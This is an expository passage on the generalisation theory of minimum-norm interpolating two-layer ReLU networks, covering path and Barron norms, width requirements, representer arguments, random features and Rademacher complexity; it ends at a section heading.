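# Minimum-norm estimators for overparameterised neural networks and their generalisation rates

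## Minimum-norm estimators, excess risk and network norms

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them so that the function's outputs match a set of examples. A network is overparameterised when it has more parameters than training examples. Infinitely many parameter settings can then usually match the examples, so the examples alone do not determine the network's predictions for new inputs. A minimum-norm estimator selects, from all the settings that reproduce the training labels exactly, one whose parameters are smallest as measured by a chosen norm.

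E, Ma and Wu (2021), in *The Generalization Error of the Minimum-norm Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved that if a two-layer network is wide enough and the target function has a finite norm, the minimum-norm solution's error on new data is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training examples. The bound depends on the number of input variables, $d$, only through the square root of a logarithm. Kernel methods, an older family that predicts from similarities between a new input and the training inputs, do far worse on such targets. Liu, Dadi and Cevher note in *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks* (2024) that these methods need a number of examples exponential in $d$ to approximate even a single neuron, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality.

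### Regression and its risks

Regression means predicting a number $y$ from an input $x$, here a list of $d$ numbers. The training data are $n$ pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ whose inputs come independently from one probability distribution. E and colleagues assume that a fixed target function $f^*$ produces every label without measurement error, so $y_i=f^*(x_i)$. They also assume that the labels and all input coordinates lie between $-1$ and $1$.

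With half the squared error as the loss, a predictor $f$ has two risks:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\,(f(x)-y)^2\right],\qquad \hat R_n(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \tfrac12\,(f(x_i)-y_i)^2.$$

The population risk $R(f)$ is the expected loss on a fresh example, and computing it requires knowing the data distribution. Training reduces the empirical risk $\hat R_n(f)$, which is the average loss on the training examples.

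The excess risk of $f$ is its population risk minus the smallest achievable population risk, which is positive when the labels contain noise. Under squared loss, the best predictor is the regression function, which gives the average label at each input. With the factor ½ above, the excess risk is half the mean squared distance between $f$ and the regression function. For example, if the noise has variance 0.2, the best predictor has risk 0.1, and a predictor with risk 0.13 has an excess risk of 0.03. With clean labels, the regression function is $f^*$ and the smallest achievable risk is zero, so the excess risk equals the population risk.

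### Infinitely many exact fits

The guarantee concerns, first of all, the two-layer network

$$f_m(x;\theta)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\mathrm{relu}(b_j\cdot x+c_j),\qquad \mathrm{relu}(z)=\max(z,0).$$

Each of the $m$ terms is a neuron with input weights $b_j$, a bias $c_j$ and an output weight $a_j$. A neuron's contribution is zero on one side of a flat boundary in input space and grows linearly on the other. The width is $m$, and $\theta$ stands for all $m(d+2)$ parameters.

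An interpolant is a predictor that fits every training label exactly, so its empirical risk is zero. A wide network has many of them. If the input weights and biases are held fixed, the $n$ conditions $f_m(x_i;\theta)=y_i$ are linear equations in the $m$ unknown output weights. When $m$ exceeds $n$ and these equations have a solution, they have a family of solutions with at least $m-n$ free directions, and letting the input weights vary adds more. *Minimum norm interpolation by perceptra* (Park, Pelakh and Wojtowytsch, 2023) cites a general result by Cooper that, for typical data, the interpolating parameters form a smooth surface of high dimension.

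Some of these solutions represent the same function, but many represent different functions, and some of those are terrible predictors. A network wide enough to fit any $n+1$ labels can fit the $n$ training labels and also take any value, say one million, at another input. Zero empirical risk alone therefore implies nothing about the population risk.

In practice large networks do much better than this freedom would suggest. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, 2014) trained two-layer networks of increasing width on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, with no explicit penalty on the weights. Thirty-two hidden neurons were enough to bring the training error to zero, yet the test error kept falling as they added more. They saw no significant overfitting even when 5 percent of the labels were random. They argued that the vast majority of exact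 fits in a large network would overfit badly, and that the optimiser must somehow reach a fit of low complexity, perhaps one of small norm. The experiments are good evidence that something other than the number of neurons limited overfitting, but it remained a conjecture that this was the norm.

### The path norm and the minimum-norm estimator

For two-layer networks E and colleagues measure size by the path norm,

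$$\|\theta\|_{P}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m |a_j|\,\bigl(\|b_j\|_1+|c_j|\bigr),$$

where $\|b_j\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the input weights. Multiplying out the product explains the name: every route from an input coordinate through a neuron to the output contributes the product of the absolute weights along it. The product also makes sense as a measure of influence. A neuron with large input weights and an output weight near zero hardly affects the prediction, and it adds hardly anything to the path norm.

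The minimum-norm estimator is then

$$\hat\theta_n\in\arg\min_\theta\ \|\theta\|_{P}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat R_n(\theta)=0.$$

The factor $1/m$ makes networks of different widths comparable. Copying every neuron doubles the width but changes neither the function nor the path norm. Many authors write the network as a plain sum and absorb the factor into the output weights, so the path norm becomes a plain sum too.

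The path norm is a property of the parameters, so networks that compute the same function can have different path norms. For example, the network $\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(x)$ computes the zero function but has a positive path norm. A measure of a function's complexity therefore has to take the smallest path norm over all networks that represent the function. When the width is unlimited, this leads to the Barron norm.

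### The Barron norm

E, Ma and Wu (2019), in *The Barron Space and the Flow-induced Function Spaces for Neural Network Models*, replace the average over $m$ neurons by an average over a probability distribution $\rho$ of neurons:

$$f(x)=\mathbb{E}_{(a,b,c)\sim\rho}\bigl[a\,\mathrm{relu}(b\cdot x+c)\bigr],\qquad \|f\|_{\mathcal B}=\inf_\rho\ \mathbb{E}_\rho\bigl[|a|\,(\|b\|_1+|c|)\bigr].$$

The infimum is over all distributions $\rho$ that represent $f$. Barron space is the set of continuous functions with finite Barron norm. A network with $m$ neurons is the special case where $\rho$ puts probability $1/m$ on each neuron, so the Barron norm of the function it computes is at most the network's path norm.

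Two theorems in the same work justify treating the Barron norm as the infinite-width version of the path norm. For any $f$ in Barron space and any width $m$, some two-layer network of width $m$ approximates $f$ with mean squared error at most $3\|f\|_{\mathcal B}^2/m$ and has path norm at most $2\|f\|_{\mathcal B}$. Neither bound depends explicitly on the dimension $d$. Conversely, if a sequence of networks with path norms at most $Q$ converges pointwise to a continuous function, that function has Barron norm at most $Q$. Among continuous functions, Barron space therefore contains exactly those that two-layer networks can approximate with bounded path norms.

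The Barron norm is named after Andrew Barron, who used a different norm, an integral of the function's Fourier transform weighted by frequency. If a similar integral weighted by the square of the frequency is finite, as it is for Gaussian bumps, then the Barron norm is finite too.

Variation spaces are closely related to Barron spaces. The variation norm of a function is the smallest total mass of output weights needed to represent it with neurons of a standard size. For ReLU neurons with the matching normalisation, it equals the Barron norm. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (2025) uses a version that leaves biases out of the norm, while Li, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces*, use one that penalises neurons less if they are active only in a small cap at the edge of the input domain. A numerical value of the norm is therefore hard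 to interpret without knowing which version it refers to.

### Weight decay as a path norm

Few practitioners minimise a path norm directly. Many use weight decay, which adds to the training loss a multiple $\lambda$ of

$$\tfrac12\sum_j\bigl(a_j^2+\|w_j\|_2^2\bigr),$$

where $w_j$ stands for the input weights of neuron $j$ and $\|w_j\|_2$ for their Euclidean length. This looks nothing like a path norm, but at the minimum the two agree.

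The reason is that $\mathrm{relu}(sz)=s\,\mathrm{relu}(z)$ for every $s>0$. Multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by $s$, divide its output weight by $s$, and its output is the same at every input. The penalty does change, to

$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{a^2}{s^2}+s^2\|w\|_2^2\right)\ \ge\ |a|\,\|w\|_2 .$$

This is the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means, and equality holds at $s^2=|a|/\|w\|_2$, where the two layers are balanced, meaning that their rescaled weights have equal norm. For example, a neuron with $a=8$ and $\|w\|_2=2$ has penalty $(64+4)/2=34$. Rescaling with $s=2$ gives $a=4$ and $\|w\|_2=4$, which lowers the penalty to $(16+16)/2=16=8\times2$, the smallest value any rescaling can achieve. Every neuron in a minimiser of the penalised loss must be balanced, since otherwise rescaling would lower the penalty without changing the fit. At the minimum, the weight decay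 penalty therefore equals $\sum_j|a_j|\,\|w_j\|_2$.

Neyshabur and colleagues proved this equivalence and used it to show that some optimal network needs at most $n+1$ neurons, however many are available. When every neuron's input weights have length one, the penalty reduces to the sum of the absolute output weights, and penalties of this form tend to produce solutions in which most terms are zero.

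Weight decay corresponds closely, but not exactly, to the path norm of E and colleagues. It measures the input weights by Euclidean length, whereas the path norm sums their absolute values, which can give a result larger by a factor of up to $\sqrt d$. The equivalence also holds only at the minimum of the penalised loss, and a network part-way through training can have badly unbalanced neurons. A positive $\lambda$ also trades some fit for a smaller norm, so the minimiser need not interpolate the data. However, Park and colleagues showed that if the width and the sample grow while $\lambda$ shrinks to zero slowly enough, the minimisers approach a function that agrees with the target wherever there are data and has the smallest norm among such functions.

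### An example in one dimension

With a single input variable and biases left out of the norm, the cost has a simple picture. A neuron $a\,\mathrm{relu}(wx+c)$ bends the graph at one point, and the slope there changes by $|a||w|$, which is exactly what the neuron adds to the norm. The bias only moves the bend, at no charge. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, proved that the smallest norm with which a network of unlimited width can represent $f$ is

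$$\max\left(\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}|f''(x)|\,dx,\ \bigl|f'(-\infty)+f'(\infty)\bigr|\right).$$

The integral is the total change of slope, which for a piecewise linear function is the sum of the slope changes at the corners. The second term accounts for functions that are steep without bending. For example, the line $f(x)=x$ has no corners, but a network needs $\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(-x)$ to produce it, which has norm 2. If the slope is zero somewhere, the integral alone gives the norm.

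The function $\mathrm{relu}(x-1)$ passes through the three training points $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(2,1)$. Its slope changes once, from 0 to 1, so its total absolute change in slope is 1. No interpolant can have a smaller total, because the average slope is 0 between the first two points and 1 between the last two, so the slope must change by at least 1.

Compare an interpolant with a spike between the first two points:

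$$2\,\mathrm{relu}(x)-4\,\mathrm{relu}(x-\tfrac12)+3\,\mathrm{relu}(x-1).$$

It fits the same three points but rises to 1 at $x=\tfrac12$. Its slope goes from 0 to 2, then to $-2$, then to 1, and the changes add up to $2+4+3=9$. A spike of the same height but half the width has a total of 17, and one a tenth of the original width has a total of 81. A bump of height 0.01 over the full interval has a total of only 1.08. A small norm therefore rules out sharp spikes between the data points but allows slight bumps.

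In this example $\mathrm{relu}(x-1)$ is the only minimum-norm interpolant, but that is not typical. If we add a fourth point, $(3,3)$, joining the points with straight lines gives $\mathrm{relu}(x-1)+\mathrm{relu}(x-2)$, which has norm 2. The single neuron $2\,\mathrm{relu}(x-1.5)$ also passes through all four points with norm 2, but the two functions differ by a half at $x=1.5$. Savarese and colleagues proved that joining neighbouring points with straight lines, with suitable slopes at the two ends, always gives a minimum-norm interpolant, in general one of many. They also trained networks of 20 and 100 neurons on the same ten points with very light weight decay, and the two networks reached the same minimal norm with visibly different functions. A useful error bound therefore has to hold for every minimum-norm interpolant, whichever one training produces.

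The path norm of E and colleagues does count biases, so $\mathrm{relu}(x-1)$ has path norm 2, and bends farther from the origin add more to the norm. With several input variables, the smallest norm needed to represent a function is harder to picture. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie and Soudry, 2019) expresses it through the Radon transform, which records the integral of a function over every hyperplane in the input space.

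### Where the idea came from

The claim that the size of the weights matters more than their number goes back to the 1990s. Learning theory then suggested that the number of training examples should grow at least in proportion to the number of weights, although networks often did well with far fewer. Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, studied classification by two-layer networks with smooth, bounded neurons, where the absolute values of the weights at each neuron sum to at most $A$. He showed that the probability of misclassifying a new example is at most an error estimate from the training set plus a term of order $A^3\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$, up to further logarithms, and that this bound does not depend on the number of neurons. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, extended this approach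 to relu networks. They introduced the sum over paths as a regulariser and worked out which norms limit a network's capacity regardless of its width. Both papers bound the error in terms of the weights that training finds, but leave open how large those weights will be. E and colleagues bounded the norm of the minimum-norm estimator in terms of the target function, so their guarantee can be stated before seeing the data.

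### From a small norm to a small error

Their argument begins by showing that an interpolant with a small norm exists. This is plausible when the labels are clean, because the target function then passes through every training point. If the width is unlimited, the target is one of the candidates, so the minimum-norm interpolant's norm is at most the target's. Li and colleagues use this comparison in their variation space, where there is always a minimum-norm interpolant with no more neurons than data points. A network of fixed width may be unable to reproduce the target, so E and colleagues instead construct an interpolating network whose path norm is at most $3\|f^*\|_{\mathcal B}$. Their construction works above a certain width, which depends on $n$ and on the training inputs, and it implies that the minimum-norm estimator satisfies the same bound.

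Bounding the path norm limits the capacity of a class of networks, even when their width is unlimited. Rademacher complexity measures this capacity by how well functions in the class can match random labels. For networks with path norm at most $Q$, it is at most of order $Q\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$.

If a class has low Rademacher complexity, the population risk exceeds the empirical risk by only a small amount for all functions in the class at once, except with a small probability $\delta$ over the draw of the training data. The minimum-norm estimator belongs to the class with $Q=3\|f^*\|_{\mathcal B}$ and has zero empirical risk, so its population risk is at most this amount, which is of order $(\|f^*\|_{\mathcal B}^2+1)/\sqrt n$ apart from the terms in $\log d$ and $\log(1/\delta)$. Quadrupling the number of examples halves this bound. Raising the target's Barron norm from 1 to 10 makes the bound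 about fifty times as large, and offsetting that increase takes about 2,500 times as many examples.

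## How a wide network fits the data without a larger norm than the target

E and colleagues build their interpolating network from two parts. One approximates the target, and the other corrects the remaining errors at the training inputs. The full network's path norm is at most three times the target's Barron norm.

### A network that almost fits

Rescaling can give every neuron $\|b\|_1+|c|=1$ without changing the function or the path norm. A neuron's output then lies between 0 and 1 on the whole input domain, and the path norm is simply the average of the $|a_j|$. Write $w=(b,c)$ for a neuron's hidden weights and $\varphi_w(x)=\mathrm{relu}(b\cdot x+c)$ for its output. A target with Barron norm $B$ has the form

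$$f^*(x)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\pi}\bigl[a(w)\,\varphi_w(x)\bigr],\qquad \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\pi}|a(w)|=B.$$

The distribution $\pi$ can be chosen so that $|a(w)|=B$ for every neuron. Neurons that would have had larger output weights simply become more probable.

E, Ma and Wu (2018) construct the approximating network in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-layer Neural Networks* using the Monte Carlo method, which replaces an expectation with the average of a random sample. They draw $m_1$ neurons independently from $\pi$ and average the terms $a(w_j)\varphi_{w_j}(x)$. At each input $x$, this average has mean $f^*(x)$, so its expected squared error is the variance of a single term divided by $m_1$, which is at most $B^2/m_1$.

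A random draw could have a large error or a large path norm, but E and colleagues use Markov's inequality to show that some draw has neither. The inequality states that a non-negative random quantity reaches $k$ times its mean with probability at most $1/k$. The mean squared error therefore reaches $3B^2/m_1$ with probability at most 1/3, and the path norm reaches $2B$ with probability at most 1/2. These probabilities add up to 5/6, so a draw avoids both with probability at least 1/6. The factor of 2 in the path-norm bound is an artefact of the argument. When $|a(w)|=B$ for every neuron, every draw has a path norm of exactly $B$.

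The same reasoning works if the error is averaged over the $n$ training inputs only. The residuals $r_i=y_i-f_{m_1}(x_i)$ then satisfy

$$\|r\|_2\le B\sqrt{\frac{3n}{m_1}} .$$

More neurons make the residuals smaller, but in general they do not make them zero.

### Correcting the errors that remain

The correcting network has $m_2$ neurons. E and colleagues draw their hidden weights independently of the target, from the uniform distribution over all $w$ with $\|w\|_1=1$, keep them fixed, and choose only the output weights $a$. These must solve $\frac{1}{m_2}\Psi a=r$, where $\Psi$ is the $n\times m_2$ matrix whose entry $\Psi_{ij}=\varphi_{w_j}(x_i)$ is the output of neuron $j$ at training input $i$.

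How large these weights must be depends on the kernel matrix of the random neurons,

$$K_{ii'}=\mathbb{E}_w\bigl[\varphi_w(x_i)\,\varphi_w(x_{i'})\bigr],$$

and in particular on its smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_n$. For a list of numbers $u=(u_1,\dots,u_n)$ of Euclidean length one, $u^\top Ku$ is the mean square of $\sum_i u_i\varphi_w(x_i)$, which measures how closely a random neuron's outputs match the pattern $u$. The smallest value over all such patterns is $\lambda_n$. If $\lambda_n$ is tiny, random neurons hardly ever produce some pattern of labels, and fitting that pattern takes very large output weights.

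A network has only finitely many neurons, so its own matrix $K^{m_2}=\frac{1}{m_2}\Psi\Psi^\top$ replaces the expectation by an average. Each entry differs from the corresponding entry of $K$ by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{m_2}$, up to a logarithm. Adding up the errors over all $n^2$ entries shows that if

$$m_2\ge\frac{2n^2\ln(4n^2)}{\lambda_n^2},$$

then with probability at least one half the smallest eigenvalue of $K^{m_2}$ is at least $\lambda_n/2$. Some choice of hidden weights therefore has this property.

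The published proof contains a scaling slip at the next step. It solves $\frac{1}{\sqrt{m_2}}\Psi a=r$, although the network divides by $m_2$, so the resulting network would output $r/\sqrt{m_2}$ instead of $r$. The repair is short. The smallest solution of the correct equation, $\frac{1}{m_2}\Psi a=r$, satisfies

$$\|a\|_2\le\frac{m_2\|r\|_2}{\sqrt{m_2\lambda_n/2}}=\sqrt{m_2}\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\lambda_n}}\,\|r\|_2 .$$

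By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the $|a_j|$ is at most $\sqrt{m_2}\,\|a\|_2$. The path norm is this sum divided by $m_2$, so it is at most $\sqrt{2/\lambda_n}\,\|r\|_2$, the bound E and colleagues state.

Substituting the bound on $\|r\|_2$ gives a path norm of at most $B\sqrt{6n/(\lambda_n m_1)}$, which is at most $B$ once $m_1\ge 6n/\lambda_n$. Placing the two networks side by side, with the output weights rescaled for the new total width, adds their outputs and their path norms. The combined network fits every label and has path norm at most $2B+B=3B$, so the minimum-norm estimator's path norm is also at most $3B$.

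The constant 3 has no special meaning. A larger $m_1$ reduces the norm needed for the correction, and the approximating network can have path norm $B$ instead of $2B$, so a sufficiently wide network built this way has a norm arbitrarily close to $B$. E and colleagues also use the construction for residual networks, with depth in place of width.

### How much width the construction needs

E and colleagues' theorem for two-layer networks combines these requirements into a single condition on the total width:

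$$m\ge\frac{8n^2\ln(2n^2)}{\lambda_n^2}.$$

No neuron's output exceeds 1, so every diagonal entry of $K$ is at most 1. The smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_n$ cannot exceed any diagonal entry, so it is also at most 1. Even with $\lambda_n=1$, a training set of 1,000 examples would need about 116 million neurons.

The true requirement is larger still, because $\lambda_n$ cannot be near 1. For the uniform distribution of hidden weights, the diagonal entries of $K$ are

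$$K_{ii}=\frac{\|x_i\|_2^2+1}{(d+1)(d+2)}\le\frac{1}{d+2}.$$

Hence $\lambda_n\le 1/(d+2)$, and the required width grows at least as fast as $(d+2)^2$. For 1,000 images with 784 pixels each, the condition requires at least $7\times10^{13}$ neurons. The theorem guarantees an error bound that hardly depends on the input dimension, but only for networks that meet this width condition.

Inputs that are close together reduce $\lambda_n$ further. If two training inputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every coordinate, then every neuron's outputs on them differ by at most $\varepsilon$. This makes it hard to fit opposite labels at the two inputs with random neurons, and $\lambda_n\le\varepsilon^2/2$. A single pair with $\varepsilon=0.01$ limits $\lambda_n$ to at most 0.00005. If an input appears twice, $\lambda_n$ is zero and no width satisfies the condition, even though repeating an example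 with the same clean label makes the data no harder to fit.

Becchetti, Russo and Skorupinski (2026), in *Dimension-Free Rank Lifting from Random Hyperplane Arrangements*, proved a lower bound in terms of the angles between inputs. They studied neurons with Gaussian weights and no biases, and inputs of length one whose pairwise angles all lie between $\theta$ and $\pi-\theta$. For relu neurons, the smallest eigenvalue is at least a constant times

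$$\frac{\theta^3}{(\log n)^{3/2}},$$

whatever the input dimension. Their proof expands the kernel as a power series in the cosine of the angle between two inputs. High powers of the cosine are tiny for distinct inputs but equal to 1 on the diagonal, so the high-order part of the matrix is nearly diagonal and has no small eigenvalues. The result does not transfer directly to E and colleagues' neurons, which have a different distribution and a different scale, but it does show how the spacing matters. Independent random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so $\theta$ is large and the eigenvalue falls only logarithmically with $n$.

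In low dimensions the inputs lie close together. *Geometry-Dependent Approximation and Stability Properties of Shallow ReLU$^k$ Networks* (2026) cites an estimate for one-dimensional ReLU neurons with evenly spaced bends, in which the $j$-th largest eigenvalue is of order $nj^{-4}$. Swapping the bends and inputs leaves the matrix unchanged apart from a reflection, so the estimate also holds for $n$ evenly spaced inputs, and setting $j=n$ gives $\lambda_n$ of order $n^{-3}$. For inputs that fill a $d$-dimensional ball, the corresponding estimate suggests that $\lambda_n$ is of order $n^{-3/d}$, with a constant that depends on $d$. This agrees with the angle bound up to logarithms, because $n$ evenly spread points are about $n^{-1/d}$ apart.

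Apart from logarithms and factors that depend on $d$, the width required by the condition therefore grows like $n^{2+6/d}$, which is $n^8$ in one dimension. With $\lambda_n=n^{-3}$, the condition would require almost $10^{18}$ neurons for a hundred evenly spaced points on a line.

Part of this requirement comes from adding up errors entry by entry. Becchetti and colleagues used sharper inequalities for random matrices and needed a width of order $n/\theta^3$, up to logarithms, to keep the smallest eigenvalue within a factor of four of its infinite-width value. If the random layer only has to fit arbitrary labels, with no limit on the norm, $(8\pi/\theta)\max(n,4\ln(1/\delta))$ neurons are enough with probability $1-\delta$. For 1,000 inputs at least half a radian apart, that is about 50,000 neurons.

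Much of the remaining width is needed to fit the data exactly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A priori generalization error for two-layer ReLU neural network* that a width above $16\gamma^2/\epsilon$ is enough to bring the average squared error on the training set below $\epsilon$, where $\gamma$ is a norm of the target based on its Fourier transform. For $\gamma=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$ this is 1,600 neurons, regardless of the number of examples. E and colleagues' 2018 bound for networks trained with a path-norm penalty, which need not fit the data exactly, reaches the $1/\sqrt n$ rate at a width of about $\sqrt n$.

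### Why $n$ neurons are enough

A geometric argument avoids random neurons and $\lambda_n$ altogether. For each choice of hidden weights $w$, list the neuron's outputs at the training inputs:

$$v(w)=\bigl(\varphi_w(x_1),\dots,\varphi_w(x_n)\bigr)\in\mathbb{R}^n.$$

Let $C$ be the convex hull of all the vectors $v(w)$ and $-v(w)$, the set of all their weighted averages. The labels are clean, so the label vector is $y=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\pi}[a(w)v(w)]$. Dividing by $B$ gives a weighted average of vectors $\pm v(w)$, so $y$ lies in $B\cdot C$.

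Carathéodory's theorem states that every point in the convex hull of a set in $\mathbb{R}^n$ is a weighted average of at most $n+1$ points of the set. In the plane, for example, some triangle with corners in the set contains the given point. We can save one more neuron by shrinking the enlarged hull until $y$ lies on its boundary, which happens at some factor $Q\le B$. A flat surface of dimension $n-1$ then touches the original hull at $y/Q$, and all the points in the weighted average must lie on this surface. Applying the theorem within the surface leaves at most $n$ points.

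These $n$ points are the neurons of an interpolating network with path norm $Q$. No network of any width can fit the labels with a smaller path norm, because $y$ would then lie in a smaller copy of the hull. The minimum-norm estimator therefore has path norm exactly $Q$ for every width $m\ge n$, and $Q$ is at most $\|f^*\|_{\mathcal B}$.

For two training points with one-dimensional inputs 0 and 1 and labels 1 and 0, the hull is the parallelogram in the plane with corners $(1,1)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The point $(\tfrac12,0)$ lies on its edge, so the hull must be scaled by $Q=2$ to reach the label vector $(1,0)$. This point is the output vector of the single neuron $\mathrm{relu}(\tfrac12-\tfrac12x)$, and doubling the neuron gives the interpolant $\mathrm{relu}(1-x)$. The point is also halfway between $(1,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, which gives the two-neuron interpolant $1-\mathrm{relu}(x)$.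 Both interpolants have path norm 2, but they differ for negative $x$.

Results of this kind are called representer theorems, meaning that a minimisation over an infinite-dimensional space of functions has a solution made of finitely many simple pieces. In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, Bach (2014) used a version of Carathéodory's theorem for cones to obtain a solution with at most $n$ neurons for general variation norms. The standard version of the theorem gives $n+1$ instead, as in *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2020). Liu and colleagues assume a width of at least $n+1$ for their training algorithm.

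E and colleagues' proof uses the width only to establish the norm bound, so this argument extends their error bound to every two-layer relu network with $m\ge n$. For 1,000 examples the sufficient width drops from more than 100 million neurons to 1,000, and the spacing of the inputs no longer matters. Replacing $3\|f^*\|_{\mathcal B}$ by $\|f^*\|_{\mathcal B}$ also lowers the error bound, by a factor of up to nine when the target's norm is large.

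The argument does not identify the $n$ neurons. Bach points out that for kernel methods, the representer theorem specifies the $n$ functions in advance, one for each training input. Here the neurons depend on the labels, and Bach found no polynomial-time algorithm for choosing them that kept the favourable sample requirements.

### Random features

In a random feature model the hidden weights are random and stay fixed, and training chooses only the output weights. The correcting network above is one example. In general the model is

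$$f_m(x;a)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\varphi(x;w_j),$$

where the $w_j$ come independently from a fixed distribution $\mu$ and the features $\varphi$ take values between $-1$ and $1$. The minimum-norm estimator is now the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm $\|a\|_2$.

The target must belong to a smaller space than Barron space. It needs a representation $f^*(x)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mu}[a(w)\varphi(x;w)]$ with the given distribution $\mu$, and its norm $\|f^*\|_{\mathcal H}$ is the smallest possible root mean square of $a(w)$. The functions with finite norm form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the type of space that kernel methods use. E and colleagues proved that if

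$$m\ge\frac{8n^2\ln(2n^2/\delta)}{\lambda_n^2},$$

where $\lambda_n$ is now the smallest eigenvalue of this model's kernel matrix $K$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over both the data and the random features, the minimum-norm estimator satisfies

$$R(\hat a_n)\lesssim\frac{\|f^*\|_{\mathcal H}^2+1}{\sqrt n}\left(1+\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)}\right).$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ omits a universal constant. The rate in $n$ is the same as for two-layer networks, but the class of targets is much narrower. A single ReLU neuron whose weights satisfy $\|b\|_1+|c|=1$ has Barron norm at most 1, but its norm $\|f^*\|_{\mathcal H}$ is generally infinite when $\mu$ spreads its probability over all possible neurons.

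The width condition limits the size of the output weights. With infinitely many features, the smallest squared norm of an exact fit is $y^\top K^{-1}y$, which is at most $\|f^*\|_{\mathcal H}^2$ because the target fits the data. With $m$ features, $\|\hat a_n\|_2^2/m=y^\top(K^m)^{-1}y$, where $K^m$ averages over the sampled features. Under the width condition, the two matrices differ by less than $\lambda_n/2$, so $u^\top K^m u$ is at least half of $u^\top Ku$ for every vector $u$. The squared norm is therefore at most twice its infinite-width value.

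Carathéodory's theorem cannot remove the condition for random feature models, because the $n$ neurons it gives may come from anywhere in the space of hidden weights, while a random feature model can use only the $m$ neurons already sampled. The convex hull of their output vectors may be very thin in the direction of the label vector. If those vectors span $\mathbb{R}^n$, the model can still fit the labels, but it may need a norm far above the target's. The condition could be weaker, but some requirement on the width or the sampled features must remain.

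### Large norms at the interpolation threshold

The problem is worst when the number of random features barely exceeds the number of examples. At $m=n$ there is typically only one exact fit, so minimising the norm has no effect. The equations are also close to degenerate, so fitting small parts of the label vector may require huge weights of opposite sign, whose contributions nearly cancel at the training inputs but not necessarily between them.

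A simplified model shows how quickly the problem fades. Suppose that the feature values at the training inputs are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The expected value of $\|\hat a_n\|_2^2/m$ is then

$$\frac{m}{m-n-1}\,\|y\|_2^2\qquad\text{for } m>n+1.$$

With $n=100$ examples, the factor multiplying $\|y\|_2^2$ is 102 at width $m=102$, about 12 at width 110, about 2 at width 200 and 1.1 at width 1,000. Real features are correlated across inputs, so the numbers differ, but the sharp rise near $m=n$ has the same cause.

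The test error follows a similar pattern. As *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) describes, it first falls and then rises as the width approaches the interpolation threshold at $m=n$, where an exact fit first becomes possible. It peaks there and falls again as the width grows further, a pattern known as double descent. *Fit without fear* (2021) explains the second descent by noting that a larger class of functions contains more interpolants, so its smallest-norm interpolant can be smoother. That interpolant should predict better if the norm measures the right kind of smoothness. The paper illustrates the peak with a random ReLU network in one dimension, which overfits badly with 30 parameters, slightly above the threshold.

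The peak can occur without label noise. *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019) derived the exact test error of random relu features in the limit where the number of examples, the width and the input dimension grow in proportion. With a linear target and no label noise, the error diverged at the threshold as the penalty on the output weights went to zero. A well-chosen penalty removed the peak. So when the hidden weights are fixed and the width is close to $n$, a minimum-norm exact fit to clean labels can still predict poorly.

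E and colleagues cite double descent as a reason to doubt that their bounds hold for models that are not sufficiently overparameterised. For two-layer networks that minimise the path norm over all their weights, however, the norm has no peak at $m=n$, and from that width onwards it is as small as at infinite width. Networks with fewer than $n$ neurons may also be able to interpolate, since they have $m(d+2)$ adjustable parameters, but the smallest path norm of an exact fit may then exceed the target's Barron norm.

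## How a norm bound limits capacity regardless of width

Once a two-layer network has at least $n$ neurons, the path norm of its minimum-norm fit is no larger than the target's Barron norm. This limits the error on new inputs only if networks with small path norms cannot fit arbitrary labels. E and colleagues show that they cannot, using a bound on Rademacher complexity that does not depend on the width.

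### Rademacher complexity

Let $\mathcal F$ be a class of functions and let $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n$ be independent random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half. The Rademacher complexity of $\mathcal F$ on the training inputs is

$$\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal F)=\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Bigl[\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i f(x_i)\Bigr].$$

For each draw of the signs, we find the function in the class that matches them best, then average how closely it matches over the draws. The signs are independent of the inputs, so a close match reflects only the flexibility of the class.

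A class with a single function has complexity zero, because positive and negative products cancel on average. If all functions take values between $-1$ and $1$, and for every pattern of signs some function equals that pattern at the training inputs, the complexity is 1, the largest possible value. A class of $N$ functions with values in this range has complexity at most $\sqrt{2\ln N/n}$, which is about 0.04 for a thousand functions and 10,000 examples.

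We can relate Rademacher complexity to prediction error by introducing a second sample of $n$ fresh examples. The gap between population risk and empirical risk is roughly the difference between the average losses on the two samples. Swapping the $i$-th examples of the two samples reverses the sign of the $i$-th difference in loss but leaves the joint distribution of the samples unchanged. We can therefore multiply these differences by random signs without changing their distribution. The largest gap over the class is then, on average, at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses.

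Without a limit on the weights, a network with $n$ or more neurons typically has infinite complexity. If it can match every pattern of signs, scaling up its output weights increases the sum proportionally, without bound.

### Why the width drops out

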